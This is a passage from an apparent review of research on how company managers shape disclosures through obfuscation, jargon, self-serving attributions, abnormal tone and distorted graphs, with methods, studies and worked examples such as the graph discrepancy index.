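The method works only if analysts' language is a good guide to how complicated the business is. But analysts hear the presentation before they ask questions, so they may pick up the manager's vocabulary. The equation would then count some of the manager's obscure language as business complexity and understate the obfuscation.

Managers can also influence who asks the questions. *Information Flow and Market Efficiency* (Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking, 2025) cites two studies in which companies favoured friendly analysts. If these analysts ask easy questions, the benchmark will be too low, and an honest technical answer will count as obfuscation.

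Bushee has since relied on a different account of the benchmark. Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the method to later calls. In a draft of the paper, they assume that managers who want to inform investors engage with analysts and encourage complex questions, while managers who want to reveal little do not engage and get simpler questions. They support this with a study in which calls were more informative when managers and analysts engaged more closely. If this assumption is right, the analysts' Fog score partly reflects the manager's willingness to talk, so it is not an independent measure of how complicated the business is.

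The draft also contains the best evidence that the two components are meaningful. Across 29,664 calls between 2006 and 2016, calls with a higher obfuscation component than the same company's other calls were followed by lower earnings growth over the next year, and calls with a higher information component were followed by higher growth. Both relationships were stronger when there were signs that the company might have managed its earnings, such as quarterly earnings that only just matched or beat the previous year's.

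We would expect this pattern if managers know bad results are coming and avoid discussing them plainly. But it might also appear if a problem that does not yet appear in the accounts takes a lot of explaining. The business variables in the equation mostly come from the accounts, so they would not reflect such a problem, and Bloomfield's objection would still apply. Researchers also cannot use this method directly on a 10-K, because a 10-K contains no analysts' questions to serve as a benchmark.

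### When jargon helps

Specialist terms make a text harder for outsiders, but they can let experts exchange precise information quickly. Barth and colleagues investigated whether this happens on earnings calls, where both managers and analysts usually have a strong background in finance. They used 137,144 calls by US companies between 2005 and 2019 and measured what share of the words in managers' answers appeared in a finance glossary with more than 8,500 entries. They excluded 45 ordinary English words that also appear in the glossary, such as "my", which is listed as the country code for Malaysia. About 6 percent of the words in the answers were jargon.

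When a company's managers used more jargon than usual, investors traded more of its shares after the call. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell, also narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with someone better informed, so a narrower gap suggests that information had spread more evenly. The narrowing was brief, and Barth and colleagues infer that a lack of precise terms delays information but does not keep it from investors permanently.

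Managers may use more jargon in quarters that are unusual in other ways, so Barth and colleagues looked for an outside reason for managers to change their language. They chose the Plain Writing Act of 2010, a US law aimed mainly at government documents. After the Act, managers of US companies used less jargon relative to managers of foreign companies. Jargon was still related to trading and spreads when Barth and colleagues used only the variation linked to the Act. This test is weaker than it looks because it compares US calls before and after October 2010, so any other change in American markets over those years could affect the result. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 removes the worst of the financial crisis but not the long recovery.

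Jargon declined after the Act, but the Fog scores of managers' answers did not. Managers also gave longer answers to questions containing financial jargon, apparently because they added plain-language explanations around the technical terms. Barth and colleagues suggest that these explanations left more room for ambiguity.

Complex reports may have lasting benefits too. *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, a University of Alabama dissertation, found that companies with complex disclosures had a better information environment than companies with simpler ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that complexity is mostly concealment, although companies with complicated businesses may also attract more analysts, who would improve the information environment regardless of the reports. Both studies concern the market as a whole, where professionals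 do much of the trading. Nonprofessional investors could still have struggled to follow the same calls and reports.

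## Do managers take credit for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones?

Managers usually take credit for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones, in shareholder letters, management discussions and earnings calls. Researchers call a statement about what caused a result an attribution, and they call this pattern self-serving attribution. Investors can check some attributions, such as those that blame the weather or the exchange rate, because other companies faced the same conditions. Outside causes are sometimes the real ones, which makes self-serving attribution hard for researchers to identify.

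### How researchers code an explanation

A coder reads through a letter or transcript for results that come with a stated cause. A sentence that only reports falling sales doesn't count. For each explained result, the coder records whether the result is good or bad and whether the cause lies inside or outside the company. Take two invented sentences:

- "Operating profit rose 12 percent as our new pricing strategy took hold." The result is good and the cause is the company's own strategy, so this is a good result with an internal cause.
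- "Sales fell 8 percent because a wet summer kept visitors away." The result is bad and the company doesn't control the weather, so this is a bad result with an external cause.

Both sentences are self-serving. But managers also thank outside causes for good results and blame themselves for bad ones, as in the real earnings calls that Chen (2012) coded for *Internal and External Attributions by Managers in Earnings Conference Calls*:

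| | Internal cause | External cause |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Interplay Entertainment returned to profit through a turnaround "which I led", its chief executive said. | Healthcare Realty Trust paid less tax, mainly because of new state legislation. |
| Bad result | Ambassadors Group lost revenue partly because one of its databases of names performed badly. | Technip's revenue slipped because the US dollar fell. |

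Coders rarely disagree about how to classify the causes that managers give for results. In a 1983 study of shareholder letters by James Bettman and Barton Weitz, two judges agreed on 94.6 percent of attributions. This shows that the coding rules are clear, but a clear rule can still misclassify a cause. *Why Do Managers Explain Their Earnings Forecasts?* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2004) counts the loss of customers as an external cause. Under that rule, a company that lost customers because its product was poor would appear to be blaming outside causes even if it was being frank.

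### What the letters show

Bettman and Weitz found the self-serving pattern in the letters they studied, and Tsang found it again in 208 reports from Singapore (*Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, 2002). In 2003 Mark Clatworthy and Michael Jones compared 50 British companies at the top of a ranking by change in profit with 50 at the bottom. Chairmen in both groups took credit for good news and blamed outside causes for bad news. *The chairman's statements and annual reports* (2009) reports the same result for the top and bottom 50 companies on the Johannesburg exchange.

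Thriving companies also make excuses for whatever went wrong, so an excuse is a poor sign of a bad year. Taking credit may be largely a habit. Merkl-Davies and Brennan describe a 2001 study of 22 Belgian companies in which the level of positive attributions stayed high over time, whether or not performance changed. But the habit is not universal. Hooghiemstra (2003) compared 278 American, Dutch and Japanese letters and found that explanations varied with culture.

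Some managers also accept blame. In 1984, Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of reports from companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies more often claimed responsibility for both good and bad results, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers had little real control over results and wanted to appear to have it. If so, accepting blame can also be impression management. Chen gives the example of Jeffrey Immelt, then head of General Electric, who said after a poor period that he should have done more to anticipate radical changes. An executive who says this also implies that he can do better next time.

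Researchers have linked both self-serving explanations and admissions of fault to higher share prices. Barry Staw and colleagues found in 1983, in letters from 81 companies, that self-serving attributions were correlated with improvements in the share price. A 2004 study of 294 annual reports found higher share prices a year later at companies that had blamed bad events on internal causes they could control. Neither correlation shows that the explanation affected the price. A company that was unlucky with the weather will probably recover however its managers explain the bad results, and so may a company whose managers have found their mistake.

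### Excuse, sincere bias or truth

A manager who blames outside causes may be making an excuse, may sincerely but wrongly believe the explanation, or may be right. Sincere bias is plausible because people show it even when they have no shareholders to persuade. Chen describes a 1964 experiment in which participants taught students whose scores the experimenter had secretly set. The participants tended to credit their own teaching when scores improved and blame the students when scores fell.

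A true excuse can still be part of a slanted record. Suppose a company's new projects add $5 million to its profit every year, while the economy adds or subtracts $10 million. Profit rises by $15 million in a good year and falls by $5 million in a bad one. Managers who blame the economy for the bad year are right, but the economy also produced two-thirds of the gain in the good year, and honest managers would mention that too. Unmentioned luck in good years is therefore better evidence of a slant than excuses in bad years. A study that combines the two can find a self-serving pattern even if every excuse is true.

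According to Tsang, Bettman and Weitz's data did not show whether managers were making motivated excuses or reasoning from the information they had. Tsang's Singapore data fit the second explanation better, but other researchers have interpreted their own results as evidence of deliberate excuses.

Managers' share sales after self-serving letters suggest that the excuses are deliberate. Managers who sincerely believe their own explanations should back them with the company's money. Chen cites a 2010 study in which Li found self-serving attributions in a large sample of management discussions. Li treated the bias as a trait that makes executives overconfident and their corporate policies too optimistic, which would be odd if they were only pretending to believe their explanations.

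Chen and a second coder found 110 attributions in 80 earnings calls, 105 of them in the prepared presentation. Most of these explanations were therefore planned, although people can sincerely believe a biased explanation they prepare. In a much larger sample, Chen also found that chief executives were less self-serving when they were new to the company or its revenue was growing quickly. Chen thinks executives hold back when they have more to lose from investors or employers. If that's right, the bias is at least partly under their control. But new chief executives may also be less self-serving because they have fewer past decisions to defend.

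### Blaming the accounts

Managers can also explain a bad result without blaming anyone. In a 1994 study of 50 Belgian directors' reports, summarised by Merkl-Davies and Brennan, Walter Aerts found that companies explained good results as clear cause and effect but used accounting terms to explain bad ones. For example, a company might write, "Profit fell owing to a higher depreciation charge." (Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years of its use.) The explanation is arithmetically true, but a reader can't learn from it whether the company bought the wrong machines. A researcher sorting causes into internal and external may not know which category it belongs in.

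Aerts's 2005 study of 167 reports found that the self-serving tendency depended on the context and on which accounting effect the managers were explaining. Aerts and Tarca's *Do Attributes of Management's Explanations of Financial Performance Matter for Analysts?* discusses their earlier study of 172 companies, in which American and Canadian companies relied more on technical accounting language than British and Australian ones did, and were less inclined to claim credit or deflect blame openly. Counting only plain excuses might therefore make the North American companies look more candid, when they had partly replaced excuses with accounting terms.

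### More explanations when results are weak

Managers also explain more when they have failed to meet a target. Zhang and Aerts, in *Management's performance justification and failure to meet earnings thresholds*, found that companies used more causal language about their performance when they made a loss, earned less than the year before or fell short of analysts' forecasts. This fits Li's finding that profits faded sooner when the management discussion contained more causal words. Those profits had not yet fallen when the managers wrote, so the managers may have known the profits were fragile and felt a need to justify them.

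Zhang and Aerts regard the extra causal language as impression management. In *Impression management and retrospective sense-making in corporate narratives*, Merkl-Davies, Brennan and McLeay (2011) interpret a similar pattern as managers trying to make sense of a bad year. Merkl-Davies and colleagues had set out to test for concealment, using findings from psychology that liars tend to write shorter and simpler stories, refer less to themselves and others, and use more emotional words. They combined six such measures into one score and calculated it for 93 chairmen's statements from British companies' 2002 annual reports.

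Companies that made a loss or whose earnings had fallen did not have the higher scores that would be expected if their chairmen were hiding bad results. Loss-makers' statements did contain more words such as "because", "think" and "know", which the researchers took as a sign that the chairmen were working out what had gone wrong.

The evidence against concealment is weaker than Merkl-Davies and colleagues suggest. They used four measures of bad results, and on one, sales growth below the industry average, the weaker companies had significantly higher scores. For another, long-term growth, the printed figures for the score are identical to those for the length of the statement, which looks like a mistake. The psychologists had also studied individuals, whereas several people usually work on a chairman's statement. And managers can use the word "because" in an excuse as easily as in an honest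 explanation. The study is better evidence that chairmen don't write like the liars in psychology experiments than that their explanations are true.

### Counting "we" and "they"

Hand coding limits most of these studies to a few hundred documents. To study 50,434 earnings calls from 2002 to 2007, Chen had a program count pronouns, on the assumption that chief executives say "I" and "we" when they name internal causes and "they" when they name external ones. The score is:

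attribution score = ln[(1 + first-person pronouns) / (1 + third-person pronouns)]

Each count is a percentage of the chief executive's words, and ln is the natural logarithm. On the average call, first-person pronouns made up 6.67 percent of the words and third-person pronouns 0.56 percent, which gives a score of ln(7.67 / 1.56), or about 1.6. More profitable companies had higher scores, as expected if executives take credit for success.

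Chen tested the score on 100 of the hand-coded attributions. It classified 74 correctly, only seven more than a program that always answered "internal" would have. It recognised 59 of the 67 internal attributions but only 15 of the 33 external ones. The examples in the table show why it missed so many external ones. Technip's executive blamed the dollar without using a pronoun, and Healthcare Realty's executive began with "We had a favorable tax rate decrease" before crediting the legislature.

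Chen's large sample is therefore weaker evidence about blame than about credit, and even the evidence about credit is ambiguous. Executives may say "we" more in good times because they are proud of the company, without claiming to have caused anything. Pronoun use may still help investors judge the accounts. Hao, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Managerial Self-References in Corporate Disclosures*, found that managers of companies with faster earnings growth used "we" more and "the company" less in their management discussions. Companies with this pattern were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

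### Do investors believe the explanations?

Baginski and colleagues studied 951 profit forecasts that managers issued between 1993 and 1996. Managers explained 72 percent of them. They gave an external cause in 56.5 percent of forecasts and an internal one in 43 percent, and some forecasts included both. Baginski and colleagues estimated that the odds of an explanation were about a third lower for good news than for bad.

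Baginski and colleagues found that when managers explained a forecast, share prices reacted more negatively to the same news and moved further for each dollar of unexpected profit. Only external explanations had this effect, perhaps because investors can check an exchange rate more easily than a strategy. The results show that investors pay attention to explanations, but not whether they recognize excuses, because the study didn't separate self-serving explanations from others.

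Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, tested this more directly. They studied 1,790 quarterly announcements by 94 companies, of which 1,023 contained self-serving attributions. They judged how plausible each attribution was by how many other companies in the industry had also released bad news, and by how closely the company's profits usually followed those of its industry and the market. For example, an airline's claim that fuel prices caused a bad quarter is more plausible if other airlines are suffering too and its profits normally rise and fall with theirs. Its claim that good management caused a good quarter is more plausible if other airlines are struggling and its profits normally don't follow theirs.

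Accounting Today's *Investors prove wise at judging self serving earnings explanations* gives the average share returns over the three days around the announcement, relative to the market:

| | Most plausible attributions | Least plausible attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit beat forecasts | +4.77% | −0.79% |
| Profit missed forecasts | −1.42% | −5.11% |

These differences are large, and later profits suggested that investors had judged well, since earnings surprises lasted or faded roughly as the plausibility of the explanations implied. However, the returns in the table may overstate the effect of the explanations. If most airlines have already announced a bad quarter, investors will expect the next airline to report one too, and its shares will fall less on the day even if its managers don't offer an excuse.

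An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher can change the excuse and keep everything else the same. Jan Barton and Molly Mercer gave 124 analysts a company's bad results with a plausible excuse, an implausible one or none. Compared with no excuse, the plausible one raised the analysts' forecasts and valuations, while the implausible one lowered them. Mercer told Emory University (2004) that investors reason things must be really bad if an implausible excuse is the best the company can find.

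Investors also seem wary of managers who take credit. In Chen's data, share prices reacted negatively to higher attribution scores. That reaction looks reasonable, because profits at companies with higher scores were less persistent. Analysts did not account for the scores in their forecasts.

Kimbrough and Wang suggest that managers may keep offering implausible explanations because they think investors might believe them. They found such explanations more often at larger companies, companies followed by more analysts, and companies where insiders were more likely to trade around the announcement. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits deliberate excuses better than sincere bias, because managers who plan to trade gain most from a favourable price. Kimbrough thinks that most individual investors probably can't measure how closely a company's profits follow its industry's, but that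 they can compare the company's explanation with its competitors' results.

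## How can a report's tone be shown to be too positive?

Managers can also make results sound better without explaining them, by choosing positive words. Researchers call the balance of positive over negative words in a text its tone, and usually measure it as a share of all words. A company that has had a good year will naturally sound positive, so a positive tone alone is weak evidence that its report is too positive. Researchers therefore estimate how positive a company's text should be given its results, then check how companies with more positive text than that later perform.

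### Counting positive and negative words

Programs usually measure tone by comparing each word in a report with lists of positive and negative words. Finance researchers often borrowed a Harvard list developed for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the list on 50,115 10-Ks and found that 73.8 percent of the words it counted as negative are not normally negative in finance. The list included "liability", "tax" and "costs", which nearly every company has to mention, and "vice", which in a 10-K is usually part of the title "vice president".

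Because words like "tax" appear in almost all 10-Ks, they mostly add noise. "Mine" causes a bigger problem, because it is common in one industry. In the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines, it accounted for more than a quarter of all the "negative" words. "Cancer" causes the same problem in drug companies' reports. A researcher using the Harvard list could easily mistake these companies' descriptions of their business for gloom.

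Loughran and McDonald made their own list by examining every word that appeared in at least 5 percent of 10-Ks and judging how companies normally use it. Their list has 2,337 negative words, and about half are also on the Harvard list. The others include "restated", "litigation" and "felony". They chose a long list partly because managers could easily learn to avoid a short one.

Loughran and McDonald's positive list has only 353 words, because companies often use positive words to deliver bad news, as in "did not benefit". The program therefore checks for "not", "never" and similar words shortly before a positive word. They saw no need to do this for negative words, since companies rarely announce good news with phrases like "not downgraded".

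To compare the two negative lists, Loughran and McDonald looked at share returns over the four days from the filing of each 10-K. Returns were lower for reports with more words from the new list, but there was no such pattern for the Harvard list. However, the correlation between the new list and returns was only −0.021, and the two lists generally produced similar results when the researchers gave less weight to very common words. Larocco (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)*, describes an analysis of more than 77,000 10-Ks that found Diction, another general-purpose program, unsuitable for measuring their tone.

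### Abnormal tone

In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) used Loughran and McDonald's word lists to separate the tone explained by a company's circumstances from the rest. They studied 14,475 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. Few rules govern the wording of these releases, and share prices usually react more to them than to 10-Ks. On average, the releases contained more positive words than negative ones, while in Loughran and McDonald's 10-Ks negative words outnumbered positive ones by almost two to one.

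For each release, Huang and colleagues calculated:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / total words

They then estimated an equation of this form for each year:

tone = a + b × earnings + c × share return + d × company size + e × volatility + f × number of business segments + … + residual

The equation has 13 explanatory variables in all. The others include the company's age, whether it made a loss, whether it beat analysts' forecasts and what analysts expect it to earn next year. The predicted value is the normal tone and the residual is the abnormal tone. Huang and colleagues left out share issues and acquisitions so that any unusually positive tone around those events would stay in the residual.

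Suppose two companies each publish a 1,000-word release with 19 positive words and 10 negative ones. Both have a tone of (19 − 10) / 1,000, or 0.9 percent. The first is a small, profitable company with one line of business, and the equation predicts a tone of 0.7 percent, so its abnormal tone is 0.2 percentage points. The second is a large conglomerate that has just made a loss, and the equation predicts a tone of 0.2 percent, so its abnormal tone is 0.7 points. In the real data, one standard deviation of abnormal tone was about 0.7 points, or seven words in every thousand.

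The 13 variables together explained only 4.4 percent of the variation in tone, so nearly all of it is in the residual, as with Li's Fog scores. A company's abnormal tone in one year barely predicts its abnormal tone in the next, so a consistently positive house style can't explain much of it.

### What happened to companies that sounded too positive

Companies with a more positive abnormal tone went on to earn less. For a company with $1 billion of assets, an abnormal tone one standard deviation higher was followed by profits about $2 million lower the next year, $2.7 million lower the year after and $4.1 million lower in the third year. The median company of that size earned about $38 million, so the third-year difference is about 11 percent of a typical profit. The estimates for the second and third years have t-statistics of only about 1.7. The evidence is stronger for operating cash flow,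 which was about $2.4 million lower in the first year and $4.2 million lower in the second, with t-statistics of 3.2 and 2.7.

Huang and colleagues also examined events that give managers a reason to influence the share price. The table shows how the odds of each event differed when abnormal tone was one standard deviation higher.

| Event | Difference in odds |
|---|---|
| Profit only just matched or beat the previous year's | +9% |
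| Profit only just matched or beat analysts' forecasts | +7% |
| Company corrected its accounts within two years because of irregularities | +11% |
| Company issued a large amount of new shares in the next year | +9% |
| Company made a large acquisition in the next year | +10% |
| Chief executive received a large grant of stock options in the next year | −8% |

A company about to sell shares wants a high price for them. An executive who is granted stock options gains if the share price is low that day, because companies often let the executive buy shares later at that day's market price. The differences are modest. About 10 percent of companies issued a large amount of shares in the following year, and odds 9 percent higher would raise that to a little under 11 percent.

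Huang and colleagues sorted the releases into ten groups by abnormal tone. They estimated that, over the three days around the announcement, shares in the most positive group returned about 0.6 percentage points more than shares in the least positive group, after allowing for the earnings news. Over the next 60 trading days, the most positive group returned 2.1 points less than the least positive, and over 120 trading days 3.8 points less. They conclude that tone misled investors until the truth became known.

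Tone probably isn't the whole explanation, because the later fall is more than six times as large as the initial rise. Investors may already have overvalued these companies before the release. Experiments are better than share prices for finding out who is most easily swayed by tone.

### Spin, noise or inside knowledge

The main objection to this method is that managers know things the equation leaves out. A manager who has just won a large contract may have good reason to sound more positive than last year's accounts justify. Accounting rules often stop companies from recording good news until it is nearly certain, so an honest manager may have to describe it in the text instead.

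As with managers' optimism in general, later earnings can help to show why a report's tone was so positive. Higher earnings would suggest that managers had inside knowledge, lower earnings would suggest spin, and no difference would suggest that the tone was just noise. Huang and colleagues found lower earnings, which is hard to explain if managers were mostly sharing good news.

Some of their other checks gave weaker results. The relationship with later profits was no longer statistically significant when they used a different finance word list, or when they added managers' published profit forecasts to the equation. Adding the forecasts reduced the sample by about three-quarters, which may explain the second result.

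Sincere but mistaken optimism would also explain why lower earnings follow an overly positive tone. An overconfident chief executive might write a glowing release, buy another company and then be disappointed by the results. Sincere optimism can't easily explain the stock option findings, because an executive who expects a good year has no reason to sound gloomier before a large grant.

### Interim statements in the UK

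British evidence suggests that unexplained tone can be informative. *Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns* (Rahman, 2019) studied interim management statements, the trading updates that EU rules required listed companies to publish for the first and third quarters of each year. The sample was 1,032 statements from 2008 to 2013 by 100 randomly chosen non-financial companies. Most were a page or two long, so Rahman could read them all and classify every clause as positive, negative or neutral.

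Coding a report by hand avoids some of the errors of word lists. In December 2013, Tesco reported that group sales had "decreased" by 0.8 percent, which Rahman coded as negative. Loughran and McDonald's list would miss this decline because the list leaves out "decreased", a word that can also describe good news, such as lower costs.

Rahman then estimated abnormal tone, which he calls discretionary tone, with the same kind of equation as Huang and colleagues. The equation explained about 5 percent of the variation in tone. Companies whose third-quarter statements were more positive than it predicted had higher earnings for the year. When discretionary tone was one standard deviation higher, annual earnings were higher by about 0.7 percent of assets, while average earnings were nearly 10 percent of assets. Most of this relationship came from negative clauses, which tended to precede bad years.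 First-quarter tone had no clear relationship with the year's earnings.

Share prices rose with discretionary tone and did not reverse over the next 60 trading days. After third-quarter statements, prices kept moving in the same direction.

In an earlier version of the study, *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, Rahman (2017) suggests that managers have more opportunity to mislead investors early in the year. By the third quarter, investors have seen other reports and could soon catch a false claim about the year's results. The annual press releases that Huang and colleagues studied usually come out early in the new financial year, when investors have less to check them against.

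This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in the earnings they examined. By the time a company publishes its third-quarter statement, its managers have a good idea of how the year will end. Huang and colleagues looked at earnings one to three years ahead. A manager could be frank about the current year and still exaggerate the prospects for the next. Rahman found no clear relationship between overall discretionary tone and the following year's earnings.

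Some of what Rahman calls discretionary tone may also be ordinary reporting. His equation uses annual figures, so it doesn't include the latest quarter's sales. If a company accurately reported that quarterly sales had risen 10 percent, he would count the clause as positive, and it might add to the company's discretionary tone.

Some of the British evidence is less reassuring. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, companies whose first-quarter statements had more positive clauses than expected went on to report lower earnings for the year, though the study covered only 184 statements. In *Earnings Management and Tone Management*, Kayed, Yang and Zhou examined the earnings calls of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies. They found a more abnormal tone in companies that had only just beaten an earnings benchmark. Huang and colleagues found a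 similar pattern in American press releases.

### Tone surprises on earnings calls

The tone of American earnings calls is also informative. Druz, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Tips and Tells from Managers*, studied calls held from 2004 to 2012 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They used each company's recent results, its share returns and the state of the market to predict how negative its managers would sound. They also allowed for each chief executive's usual way of talking, so that a habitually gloomy one wouldn't count as a warning sign. They call the difference between the actual and predicted tone a tone surprise.

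When managers sounded more negative than predicted, their companies earned less in the next quarter. After a presentation whose tone was one standard deviation more negative than predicted, analysts cut their earnings forecasts for the next quarter by an average of about 2.5 percent. Share prices also fell and did not recover over the following weeks.

Managers may not have meant to reveal any of this. Druz and colleagues distinguish a "tip", which a manager gives on purpose, from a "tell", which a manager gives by accident. Informative tone is weak evidence that a manager is being candid, because someone who is trying to hide a problem may still reveal it.

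Druz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Huang and colleagues partly because they studied quarterly calls and the next quarter's earnings, rather than annual press releases and earnings years ahead. The direction of the surprise probably matters as well, since unexpected negativity predicted lower earnings more strongly than unexpected positivity predicted higher ones. Rahman also found that most of the useful information was in negative clauses. An unexpectedly gloomy report is easier to believe than an unexpectedly cheerful one, because managers often gain by sounding cheerful but usually have little to gain by sounding gloomy without good reason.

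### What managers gain

Several people may write a press release, but investor relations staff and analysts told Huang and colleagues that the chief executive normally approves the final text. The chief executive's own pay is therefore a sensible place to look for a motive.

*The Dark Side of Market Feedback* (2021) examines chief executives whose pay is especially sensitive to swings in the share price. Stock options can make pay sensitive in this way, because the holder profits when the price rises sharply but can let the options expire if it falls. These executives were more likely to use an abnormally positive tone after share prices in their industry had risen. As in the study by Huang and colleagues, abnormal tone was followed by higher returns around the announcement and lower returns afterwards.

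Executives who managed tone in this way also exercised more options and sold more shares around the announcement, before the price fell back. Like managers' share sales after self-serving letters, these sales suggest intent, though some executives may have sold just to diversify their savings.

Managers may also turn to tone when they have less room to adjust the accounts. A company that has inflated its profits in the past often accumulates assets on its balance sheet, which makes it harder to inflate profits again. Huang and colleagues found that such companies relied more on tone, relative to accounting adjustments, than other companies did, but the correlation was only 0.08.

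### Different tones on the same day

All these studies depend on an equation that predicts how positive a company should sound. Researchers can partly avoid this dependence by comparing two documents in which the same company discusses the same results, such as a press release and the transcript of an earnings call. If the press release is much more positive, the results can't explain the difference.

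Huang and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Davis and Tama-Sweet compared press releases with management discussions. When managers had strong incentives to influence investors, the management discussion was more pessimistic than the press release, and a pessimistic management discussion predicted poor earnings. These managers seem to have published the bad news but kept it out of the press release, which moves the share price most.

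*Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared earnings press releases with the earnings calls held around the same time. When their tones differed, share prices drifted down for about two months, and profitability and revenue growth later weakened. Differences in tone were more common at companies that were performing badly or in financial distress. The differences were larger when managers shifted their emphasis between the release and the call on subjects open to interpretation, such as forecasts and profit figures outside the standard accounting rules.

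After a mismatch, investors traded less than usual and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Tabatabaei infers that the mixed messages left investors unsure, since investors who merely disagreed would have traded more. Company insiders also sold more shares within a week. The top executives mostly sold under prearranged trading plans, while more junior insiders sold without such plans. Tabatabaei argues that the executives planned both the mixed message and the sale. But a prearranged sale might have gone ahead whatever the press release said, so the junior insiders' sales are easier to interpret as a response to the delayed price reaction.

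Tabatabaei also tested whether the mismatch could be accidental by having a language model write a press release from each call transcript. The model's releases matched the tone of the calls much more closely than the companies' own releases did. This is weaker evidence against an accidental mismatch than Tabatabaei suggests, because a text based on a transcript tends to have a similar tone. Calls also include analysts' questions, which managers don't write. Druz and colleagues found that analysts used about 1.7 negative words for every positive one, and that managers gave more negative answers to more negative questions. A company with worrying results could therefore sound gloomier on the call than in its press release without planning to.

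Druz and colleagues made a similar comparison within the call, between the tone of managers' prepared remarks and the tone of their answers. When the two differed, in either direction, earnings in the next quarter tended to be lower.

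## Do companies select and distort graphs to flatter their results?

Many companies do. In most of the countries researchers have studied, companies are more likely to graph their results after a good year, and when they draw a graph out of proportion to the numbers, the distortion usually makes them look better. *Analyst Following, Country's Financial Development, and the Selective Use of Graphical Information* (Melis and Aresu, 2019) notes that graphs in annual reports are generally voluntary and unaudited, so managers can largely decide what to graph and how. Distorted graphs are easier to identify than slanted prose, because readers can measure a bar and compare its height with the number it represents.

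### Selection, distortion and decoration

Suppose a company's profit has risen from $100 million to $110 million. The company could include a graph of profit this year and drop it the next time profit falls, or start the graph in an unusually bad year. Researchers call both selectivity. It could also draw the second bar 30 percent taller than the first, although profit rose only 10 percent. This is measurement distortion. A common method is to start the vertical axis above zero, which cuts the same amount off every bar. The company could also draw attention to the good news with a bright colour, a 3-D effect or a prominent position, which researchers call presentational enhancement.

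Presentational enhancement is the least studied of these practices, according to *The (mis)use of graphs* (Bravo, 2020). The average graph broke 1.4 design rules in a study of Norwegian companies and 1.9 in a study of Portuguese ones. Common faults included 3-D effects and a different colour for the latest year. These faults are weak evidence that a company meant to flatter its results, since it may have chosen a 3-D bar chart out of poor taste.

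A graph can also mislead when every point is plotted correctly. If a designer makes a line graph taller and narrower, the same growth looks steeper. Statisticians recommend a slope of about 45 degrees, at which people judge rates of change most accurately. In a laboratory experiment, Beattie and Jones (2002, *The impact of graph slope on rate of change judgements*) found that poorly chosen slopes distorted people's judgements of company performance.

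### Companies graph their good years

Vivien Beattie and Mike Jones carried out many of the surveys of corporate graphs. In *The use and abuse of graphs in annual reports* (Beattie and Jones, 1992), they examined the 1989 reports of 240 large UK companies. About 65 percent graphed at least one key financial variable, and companies with good results were significantly more likely to use financial graphs.

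That comparison leaves open whether successful companies produce more attractive reports every year. Beattie and Jones (2000), in *Changing graph use in corporate annual reports*, addressed this by following 137 large UK companies from 1988 to 1992. Whether an individual company graphed its key results also depended on how well it was doing. This is the best evidence of selectivity, because a permanent house style can't explain it.

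Closer scrutiny does not seem to discourage companies from using graphs selectively. Melis and Aresu studied the largest non-financial companies in France, Germany, Italy and the UK from 2006 to 2009. Companies were more selective when more analysts followed them and when their home country had more developed financial markets, although earlier studies had found that analysts discouraged slanted prose. Melis and Aresu suggest that companies under more pressure to perform have more reason to look successful. *Impression management*, a comparison of 300 companies in six European and English-speaking countries, also found some evidence that the problem was greater in countries with strong capital markets. Selectivity was clearest in the United States and Australia, and for graphs of earnings.

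Some other evidence for selectivity is weaker than it looks. *Impression management in annual reports of the largest European companies* (Falschlunger, Eisl, Losbichler and colleagues, 2015) examined 4,683 graphs that 50 companies published over seven years. Of the graphs covering more than five years, 86 percent showed favourable trends. But sales and profits at very large companies usually grow over that long a period, partly because of inflation, so companies that chose their graphs honestly would also show mostly favourable trends.

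A few studies have found no selectivity. Bravo cites a study of Norwegian reports for 2014, and *Graph Usage in Financial Reports* (Bastardo, 2015) found none among companies listed in Lisbon in 2013, although many of their graphs were distorted.

### How to measure a distorted graph

The usual measure of distortion is the graph discrepancy index, which researchers adapted from the statistician Edward Tufte's "lie factor" of 1983:

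graph discrepancy index = (percentage change on the page / percentage change in the data − 1) × 100

If profit rises by 10 percent and the bar grows by 30 percent, the index is (30 / 10 − 1) × 100 = 200. An accurate graph scores zero. A positive score means the graph exaggerates the change, and a negative score means the graph understates it.

The index becomes unstable when the data hardly change. In an example from the Journal of Accountancy, a figure rises from $204 to $208, or by 1.96 percent. Because the axis starts at $200, the bar grows from 4.1 to 8.25 centimetres, or by 101.2 percent, and the index is 5,064. That graph is very misleading, but a harmless one can also get a high score. Suppose sales rise by 0.5 percent and a 5-centimetre bar grows by 1.5 percent. The index is 200 again, although the new bar is only half a millimetre too tall. If sales don't change, the index is undefined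 because the formula divides by zero.

Mather, Mather and Ramsay (2005), in *An investigation into the measurement of graph distortion in financial reports*, proposed comparing the last bar with the height it should have had:

correct height = height of first bar × (last value / first value)

relative graph discrepancy = (actual height of last bar − correct height) / correct height

Here are the same examples on the new measure, assuming that the first bar in the profit graph is 5 centimetres tall:

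| Example | Actual height | Correct height | Old index | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit up 10%, bar up 30% | 6.5 cm | 5.5 cm | 200 | 0.18 |
| Sales up 0.5%, bar up 1.5% | 5.075 cm | 5.025 cm | 200 | 0.01 |
| $204 to $208, axis from $200 | 8.25 cm | 4.18 cm | 5,064 | 0.97 |

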